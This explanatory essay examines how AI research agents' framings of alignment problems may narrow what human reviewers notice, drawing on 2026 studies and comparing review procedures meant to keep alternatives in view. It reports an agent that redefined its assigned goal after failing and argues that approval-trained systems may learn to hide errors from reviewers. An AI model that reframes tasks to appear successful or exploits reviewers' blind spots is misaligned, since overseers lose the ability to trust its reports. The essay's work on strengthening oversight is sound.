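The sycophancy paper shows where an AI's framing could get past human reviewers, although people had set most of the problem. Chen and colleagues chose the ten alignment failures, the tests and the scoring rule. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each test. In a briefing, they gave the agents the model's current score on every test the agents were trying to improve, with a hint about how to raise it. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, chose the training methods and data and explained why these should work.

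In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people supplied the measure of success in that project too.

The agents in the study of ten failures varied little even in the choices left to them. 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, also list a bias towards defaults from training data among the recurring failures in their four attempts at autonomous research. One of the four produced a paper that passed both human and AI review at an experimental venue for AI-written work. Its framing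 may have been sound, but reviewers who learned the field from the same literature will find a default hard to notice.

Automated monitors checked every method before training. One checked for forbidden data, and another rejected papers that didn't match the code or omitted details needed to reproduce the run. Neither was designed to check for a missing explanation.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test. Both sides tried to improve the same scores, so the contest can't show whether the researchers would have chosen different scores if asked to define the problem themselves.

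A framing set by people needs scrutiny too. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods largely preserve general capability, but they counted a method as failing only if its 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's score. With tests of 200 to 300 questions, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. A reviewer who accepted this criterion would see ten passes, although scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten cases share five models and one set of questions, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests a real loss of capability. Chen and colleagues disclose the drops in an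 appendix and say that the check rules out a collapse, not a smaller loss.

Descriptions of the study's scope also differ. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The paper's title is more accurate because the agents need a test to improve on, so they can't work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, does warn that even the more open-ended evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

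### Reviewers who already had a view

Kirgis and colleagues let agents make more of the framing choices. They took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents chose the hypotheses, data and measures. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

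The first question was whether people can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that the traits looked hand-picked and suggested starting from an established set, such as the five used in personality psychology. He also thought the measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of each trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

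The second question had more to do with reliability than alignment. The agent had to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. After several attempts failed, the agent changed the goal and argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. If he had accepted the new goal, he might have checked only whether the agent had run the failed tests properly.

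Both authors had worked on their questions for months, which probably helped them. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, and he recognised its alternative detector as a version of earlier research. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create a space of traits that people could search when training future models. This was the most direct challenge to the agent's framing, but Africa made it in a side comment and said he wouldn't include it in a review, so an experiment that counted only criticisms in submitted reviews would have missed it.

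Other criticisms didn't require a prior view. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form also criticized the hand-picked traits, the questionable measure and the weak basis for ruling out a detector. In their comparison of human and AI criticisms, Kirgis and colleagues list no AI counterpart to Africa's side comment. Perhaps a prior view helps most in noticing what a paper leaves out, but one remark about one paper is very weak evidence for that.

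Having a prior view can also make a reviewer unfair. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing authors may have preferred their own approach and knew an AI had written the papers. An agent that misses the point of someone else's study may still have found another point worth pursuing. The reviewers' familiarity with the question could therefore have made them less likely to adopt the agent's framing, but also less open to alternatives to their own.

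Neither study directly measured whether an AI's framing makes reviewers of its research stop considering alternatives. Chen and colleagues weren't studying reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues had no unaided baseline and no group of comparable experts who read the agent's paper without having worked on the question. For now, any estimate of the effect in alignment research has to come from other tasks, such as physicians working from an AI's list of diagnoses.

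### Would more reviewers help?

An organisation might hope that if one reviewer misses an alternative, another will raise it. If each of *n* reviewers has the same chance *p* of doing so, and their chances are independent, then:

probability that at least one reviewer raises it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four reviewers who haven't read the AI's write-up each have a 30% chance of asking whether a less sycophantic chatbot has become stubborn. The chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If reading the write-up lowers each reviewer's chance to 10%, the group's chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and it would take fourteen reviewers to bring it back to at least 76%.

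Even fourteen reviewers may not be enough, because they all read the same text. Suppose half of the AI's write-ups left each reviewer with a 20% chance of thinking of stubbornness, while the other half presented the quiz so convincingly that nobody thought of it. The average would still be 10%, but four reviewers would catch the omission in 30% of write-ups instead of 34%. Fourteen would catch it in 48% instead of 77%, and no number of reviewers could catch it in more than half.

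An organisation that knew only the average would therefore expect too much from a larger panel. Because they trained in the same field, reviewers may also share blind spots unrelated to the write-up. The experts who reviewed papers for *Nature* journals rarely made the same criticism, but they could still have shared a blind spot about the question itself.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a similar problem when people combine many studies to judge whether a system is safe. If ten papers by AI agents all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong together, even though they may look like ten separate pieces of evidence. The danger grows if agents choose the measures of success, because a flaw in one measure affects every later study aimed at improving scores on it.

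Training could make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones people don't catch. If reviewers reward clean experiments and rarely question the problem, the systems may learn to produce clean experiments on whatever problem is easiest to present, even without any intent to deceive. Neither of the 2026 studies tested this prediction.

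### How AI framings could widen research

People's framings are narrow too, so removing the AI's wouldn't necessarily leave reviewers with a broad view. For the deception tests in the study by Chen and colleagues, the best human idea and the best AI method shared a core approach, which was to train the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure. The history of the aether also shows that a whole field can hold on to a mistaken idea even when no AI is involved.

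An AI can also suggest options that people miss. Chen and colleagues ran two further agents that could use a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The winning methods scored 64 out of 100 for novelty on sycophancy and 66 on power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The winning methods also did at least as well on the target tests as methods found without the novelty requirement. In more open-ended conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. However, people had already defined the problems that these methods addressed, so the results don't show that an agent would propose a better problem.

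The personality study comes closer. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers and found that it adopted the style without the harmful behaviour. Africa considered this finding significant because it was unexpected. He also suspected that the harmful behaviour didn't appear largely because the agent's datasets were small and homemade, so the result may not hold up. Although he rejected the paper, the agent's separation of style from behaviour gave him something new to think about.

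A reviewer who reads such a paper may gain one alternative and lose another. The AI's framing would widen research overall if the alternatives it added were worth more than those it displaced. Counting only what reviewers lose would exaggerate the harm, but the agents' new ideas must still be weighed against the better ones reviewers might have had.

Later experiments may also expose a bad framing that reviewers accepted. Chen and colleagues tested the winning methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in conversations where another AI invented new situations. The methods passed most of these tests, which is good evidence that the agents hadn't merely learned the original benchmarks. But the researchers deliberately chose an unseen benchmark that measured the same kind of failure, so it couldn't show that a different kind mattered more.

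In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate alignment research. This could give alignment some of the error correction that Bowkis and colleagues find lacking, at least for failures that researchers can safely reproduce in the laboratory. For example, an agent could easily test whether a model trained to resist pressure still accepts valid corrections, as long as somebody thought to ask for that test.

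## Which review procedures keep alternatives in view?

An organisation can make reviewers more likely to ask for a missing test by changing what they see, when they see it, or what they have to write down. Warning users of opinionated writing assistants about the AI's bias did little to help, so procedures that change the review itself look more promising. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from people judging answers, and applying it to problem framings is an extrapolation.

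### Writing a framing before reading the AI's

In formulate-first review, reviewers write down their own framing of the problem before they read the AI's. For the invented sycophancy paper, the procedure could have five steps:

1. Someone who hasn't read the AI's paper writes a one-page brief with the company's complaint and the purpose of the work, and gives reviewers access to the chatbot before and after training.
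2. Each reviewer writes down what question they would ask, how they would measure success, and at least three possible explanations for an improvement.
3. The organisation saves this list so that nobody can change it later.
4. The reviewer reads the AI's paper and marks each item on the list as answered, ruled out by the evidence, or missing.
5. The reviewer gives a reason for dropping any item, and the editor sees the original list next to the finished review.

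A reviewer who wrote "does it still accept corrections?" in step 2 will see that question again on the saved list in step 4, even if the quiz has made them forget it. But the list can only preserve what the reviewer would have raised anyway. In the invented experiment, formulate-first review could recover the 18 percentage points lost to the AI's framing, but it wouldn't help the 70 of 100 reviewers who don't think of stubbornness even unaided. It would also fail if someone copied the brief from the AI's introduction.

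*Timing Matters* (2025) recommends a similar order for brainstorming, because a language model that joins too early may commit people to one direction. Experiments on whether the person or the AI judges first have mostly measured people's answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. With so few radiologists, this difference could be due to chance.

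Diagnosing first seems to have reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who diagnosed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The procedure added almost no time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Earlier experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. One found that people relied less on wrong advice if they answered first, another found marginally better predictions, and a third found no difference.

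The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Reviewers who hold to their own lists this firmly would keep good alternatives in view, but also objections that the AI's evidence has already answered. The expert chess players who couldn't see a better solution than the smothered mate had thought of that mate themselves, so a reviewer's own framing can also block better ones.

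In a newer trial, physicians did no better overall when they assessed a case before seeing the AI's assessment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 physicians to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians who wrote their own assessment first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%. The 3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Writing their own assessment first took physicians about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions.

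The trial also found that the AI can anchor on the person's answers. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In 48% of the cases sampled, the AI's supposedly independent list then contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%, even though those physicians could have copied from its list. A reviewer who pastes their own framing into a chatbot and asks what is missing may therefore get much of it back. It would be safer to ask the chatbot for its framing in a separate session and compare the two framings.

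### Biases that people carry to the next case

Formulate-first review protects one review at a time, but people who work with the same AI repeatedly can start making its errors themselves. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 197 people decided whether images of tissue showed an invented disease. They only had to check which of two colours covered more of the image. An AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about those with one mix of colours. Half of the participants worked with the AI and then without it, and the others did the reverse.

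| Order | Errors on the affected images, first phase | Errors on the affected images, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

Practicing without the AI first did not visibly protect people from its bias, though Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The group that had classified the images almost perfectly alone made as many mistakes with the AI as the group that started with it. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made errors. Those who started with the AI also kept making its mistakes after it was removed. This lingering effect was smaller in an earlier experiment with the same task, where people who had used the AI had an error rate of 18%, compared with 5% for people who never had.

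Participants in this study practised on earlier images but didn't commit to an answer on each new one before seeing the advice, so it did not test formulate-first review. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) did require that commitment. In one condition, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad", and could then change theirs. They changed 32.7% of the answers that differed from the AI's. People who saw another person's answers instead of the AI's changed only 11.3% of the answers that differed.

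The participants' initial answers also changed, which is more troubling for formulate-first review because committing to an answer each time didn't stop them from learning the AI's bias. Before they worked with the AI, they called about half of the groups of faces sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61% sad in their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's response to the same faces.

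People can also learn useful things from an AI system. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their own estimates were off by an average of 15.0 points before they worked with an accurate algorithm and 13.5 points afterward. A reviewer may likewise learn a good success measure from an AI system and apply it to later papers, but may also pick up the system's omissions. After reading 30 papers that measure sycophancy with a quiz, a reviewer may write "quiz score" on their own list before opening the next paper.

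Judging faces is much simpler than framing a research problem, and these participants had little reason to trust their first impressions. The radiologists revised far fewer judgments. Still, an organisation shouldn't treat lists written by reviewers who know a system's work as an unaided baseline. It could include some reviewers who have never read that system's papers and check whether the other reviewers' lists become narrower over time. The main difficulty would be finding enough newcomers with the right expertise.

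### Considering the opposite

A reviewer who would never think of stubbornness needs a reason to search further. Psychologists have tested simply asking people to consider the opposite. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had people with firm views on the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Participants were less biased when they asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't help. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave car experts a high or low figure for the value of a used car. The figure had less influence on experts who first had to give arguments against it.

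The remedy fits the selective accessibility account of anchoring because it brings to mind facts that the anchor would otherwise crowd out. It takes a reviewer only a few minutes. But the experts knew what they were estimating, so every reason they gave was relevant to the right question.

A reviewer of the sycophancy paper might only negate the AI's claim. The AI claims that the training made the chatbot abandon fewer correct answers, so the reviewer looks for reasons to believe that it didn't and comes up with a lucky training run, leaked test questions and a small sample. These all concern whether the score really fell. Stubbornness isn't on the list because a stubborn chatbot really does abandon fewer correct answers. The reviewer could do the exercise perfectly, correctly conclude that the claim is true, and still miss that the chatbot had become stubborn.

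Lord and colleagues' question may work better here because it reverses the result but keeps the method the same. Would the reviewer have trusted the quiz if the score had stayed at 42%? Someone who would have blamed the quiz for a failure has a reason to doubt it after a success. Another option is to accept the claim but assume the purpose was not achieved: "Suppose the score fell as reported and the company received more complaints. What happened?" Obvious answers include stubbornness and a chatbot that defends its facts but still encourages impulsive acts.

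### Forcing people to stop and think

Designers of AI tools use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Examples include formulate-first review and a required question about the AI's assumptions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick decision.

The evidence on forcing functions, which are procedures meant to make people think, is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. It also cites a study of 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. They were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

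Ghosh and colleagues concluded from their trial of AI plans that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, though the two analyses described earlier leave some doubt about this. They also concluded that adding a second prompt might not help or might even do harm. Participants, however, found it more helpful to imagine that a step had changed. An organisation that chooses a review form by asking reviewers which one they like could therefore pick a less effective one.

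Reviewers may also start answering compulsory questions by rote. If they have to name an assumption in every paper, they can write "assumes the test set is representative" each time without thinking further. The form would also need questions about the company's purpose, not only about the steps in the paper, to get reviewers to examine the choice of problem.

### Questions from an AI

An AI can also help people search for alternatives, but much depends on how it does so. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this in a preregistered trial with 486 participants, who had to find new uses for parts of a car, such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The others first wrote down an idea of their own and then received one of three kinds of help:

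- In the model-led version, the AI rewrote the idea, and the person could edit the result.
- In the suggestion version, the AI proposed alternatives and ways to develop the idea, and the person did the writing.
- In the question version, the AI offered relevant facts and an analogy from another field, then asked questions about the idea the person had chosen to develop.

The researchers measured diversity by converting ideas into numerical representations of their meaning and calculating how far each was from the average of the group's initial ideas. Diversity rose by 0.07 when the AI asked questions, fell by 0.03 when it made suggestions, and fell by 0.09 when it rewrote the ideas. Participants in all three groups wrote their own idea first, so writing first was not enough to prevent narrowing. The change in diversity depended on what the AI did afterwards.

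In a sample of 20 conversations from the model-led version, 90% of people accepted the AI's rewriting. In the question version, one participant who had proposed using car cameras for video calls learned that the cameras could see in the dark and turned the idea into a security system.

People found the question version much more demanding than the model-led one, by 0.86 standard deviations. Four raters from a car manufacturer's innovation department scored the ideas, and by their ratings the model-led version improved quality the most over working alone, by 0.55 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the question version. The final ideas from the question version were no more diverse than those of people who chatted freely with the AI, so the trial doesn't show that questions work better than every ordinary use of a chatbot. Maier and colleagues report that a second experiment, in which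 640 people invented products for students, supported their main findings.

The results suggest that an AI that asks "Who complained about this chatbot, and what happened to them?" would help reviewers more than one that drafts their objections. *AI Watchdog* mentions a related finding, that people judged information better when a system presented its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. But participants in the car trial were inventing things within a task the researchers had set. Similarly, an AI that asks only about the quiz would help reviewers explore the quiz rather than alternatives to it.

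### Alternatives from an AI

Competing arguments counteracted a one-sided framing in the experiments on urban growth, and people who read an AI's arguments for both answers deferred to the AI less. Both times, the researchers already knew which alternative to supply. An AI that generates alternatives for a new paper has to find them itself, and its instructions may exclude the most important ones.

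A good example is the system in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026), which uses AI agents to reproduce published findings from a large US cancer registry and then test whether other reasonable analyses would change them. For each of 20 papers, one agent selects up to 20 of the original researchers' choices, such as which patients they included, which outcome they measured and which statistical model they used. It proposes alternatives and reruns the analysis with only one choice changed each time.

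The question stays the same throughout. The researchers instructed a second agent to choose alternatives "addressing the same research question". A third agent analysed the data independently, but started from a question that the researchers had derived from the paper. Keeping the question fixed makes sense for a test of robustness, because a different answer to another question wouldn't show that the original finding was fragile. However, the system can't detect when a paper asked the wrong question.

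Such a system could still widen a review when the question is fixed. In the sycophancy paper, the AI tested only objections to correct answers, a choice much like deciding which patients to include. A robustness agent might add objections to wrong answers and discover that the chatbot rejects valid corrections. Whether it did so would depend on the wording of the question. The new test would be relevant if the question was whether the training reduces sycophancy, but the agent would have good reason to leave it out if the question was whether the training stops the chatbot from abandoning correct answers.

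Generated alternatives also take up experts' time. The system flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings (9.5%) as ones that a reasonable alternative might seriously change. Experts examined ten of these flags and found that nine did not establish such a change, while the tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, and they exclude alternatives the system never proposed. But if most flags are false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss valid ones too.

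### Giving reviewers different materials

All of these procedures require one person to keep their own view while taking in someone else's. An organisation could instead divide the work, so that some reviewers read the AI's paper and others see only the research area or the raw data.

The figures from the invented experiment, rounded to the nearest ten, show what this split review could gain. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of raising stubbornness without the AI's paper and a 10% chance after reading it. If four independent reviewers all read the paper, the chance that at least one raises it is 34%. If only two read it, the chance is:

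1 − 0.7² × 0.9² = 60%

The gain comes with weaker ordinary checking, because fewer reviewers read the paper. Suppose the test questions had leaked into the training data, and each person who read the paper had a 50% chance of noticing. Four readers would catch the leak 94% of the time, but two would catch it 75% of the time. An organisation that wanted both kinds of protection would need more reviewers.

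*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a related division of labour for questions with two possible answers. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

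The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than giving advice when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. For missing alternatives, the loss matters more than the average, because an AI whose paper omits a reasonable explanation has by definition failed on that point. The loss occurs partly because people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI even without seeing its answer. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

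Split review should combine the reviewers' lists instead of taking a vote. If three of four reviewers don't list stubbornness, that isn't evidence against it. Agreement between a reviewer and the AI shouldn't end the review, since both may have overlooked the same thing.

The material given to the separate reviewers determines which of the AI's choices they can avoid. If they get the raw data from the AI's experiment, they may find explanations that the AI missed, just as the students without a hypothesis found the gorilla more often. But the data consist of answers to 600 quiz questions, so the AI has already chosen the research question and most of the success measure for them. Giving them the conversations that led to complaints would leave more of these choices open, though the conversations would take longer to read.

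Reviewers who know only that the company wants a less sycophantic chatbot can question everything, but they may also propose more studies, on topics such as flattery, loneliness and bad medical advice, than one paper could cover. Someone has to decide which of these ideas count as gaps in the paper, and the AI's framing may influence that decision if the person has already read the paper. Requiring a written reason for each rejected idea would at least leave a record that others can challenge.

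### Comparing and combining the procedures

The table lists the part of the AI's output that each procedure could protect and how well the evidence supports that use. "Answer" means the AI's conclusion.

| Procedure | What it could protect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate-first review | Question, success measure and explanations that the reviewer would raise unaided | Indirect and mixed: answering first sometimes reduces agreement with the AI, but people can still learn its bias |
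| Considering the opposite | Answer, or also the success measure and explanations if the prompt concerns the purpose of the work | Good for numbers and for judging evidence fairly, weak for framings |
| Forced reflection | Answer and the assumptions behind steps on the page | Mixed even for answers |
| Questions from an AI | Explanations, and the success measure if the questions reach it | Moderate for the range of people's own ideas, indirect for review |
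| Alternatives from an AI | Explanations and some details of the success measure, but not the question | Weak: experts checked only ten flagged findings |
| Separate reviewers with only the research area | Question, success measure and explanations | Indirect: independent judgments improve average accuracy on fixed questions, but not when the AI is wrong |
| Separate reviewers with the raw data | Explanations | Weak: one small experiment with students |

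An organisation can combine several of these procedures, but the order matters. A reviewer can write down a framing, explore the data, read the paper, and only then answer an AI's questions or look at its alternatives. If the AI's alternatives came first, they would influence everything the reviewer wrote afterwards, and nobody could tell which ideas the reviewer would have had alone. For a minor paper, a short formulate-first step may be all that is worth doing. If the company plans to retrain every chatbot it sells because of the result, adding two reviewers who have never seen the quiz would cost little by comparison.
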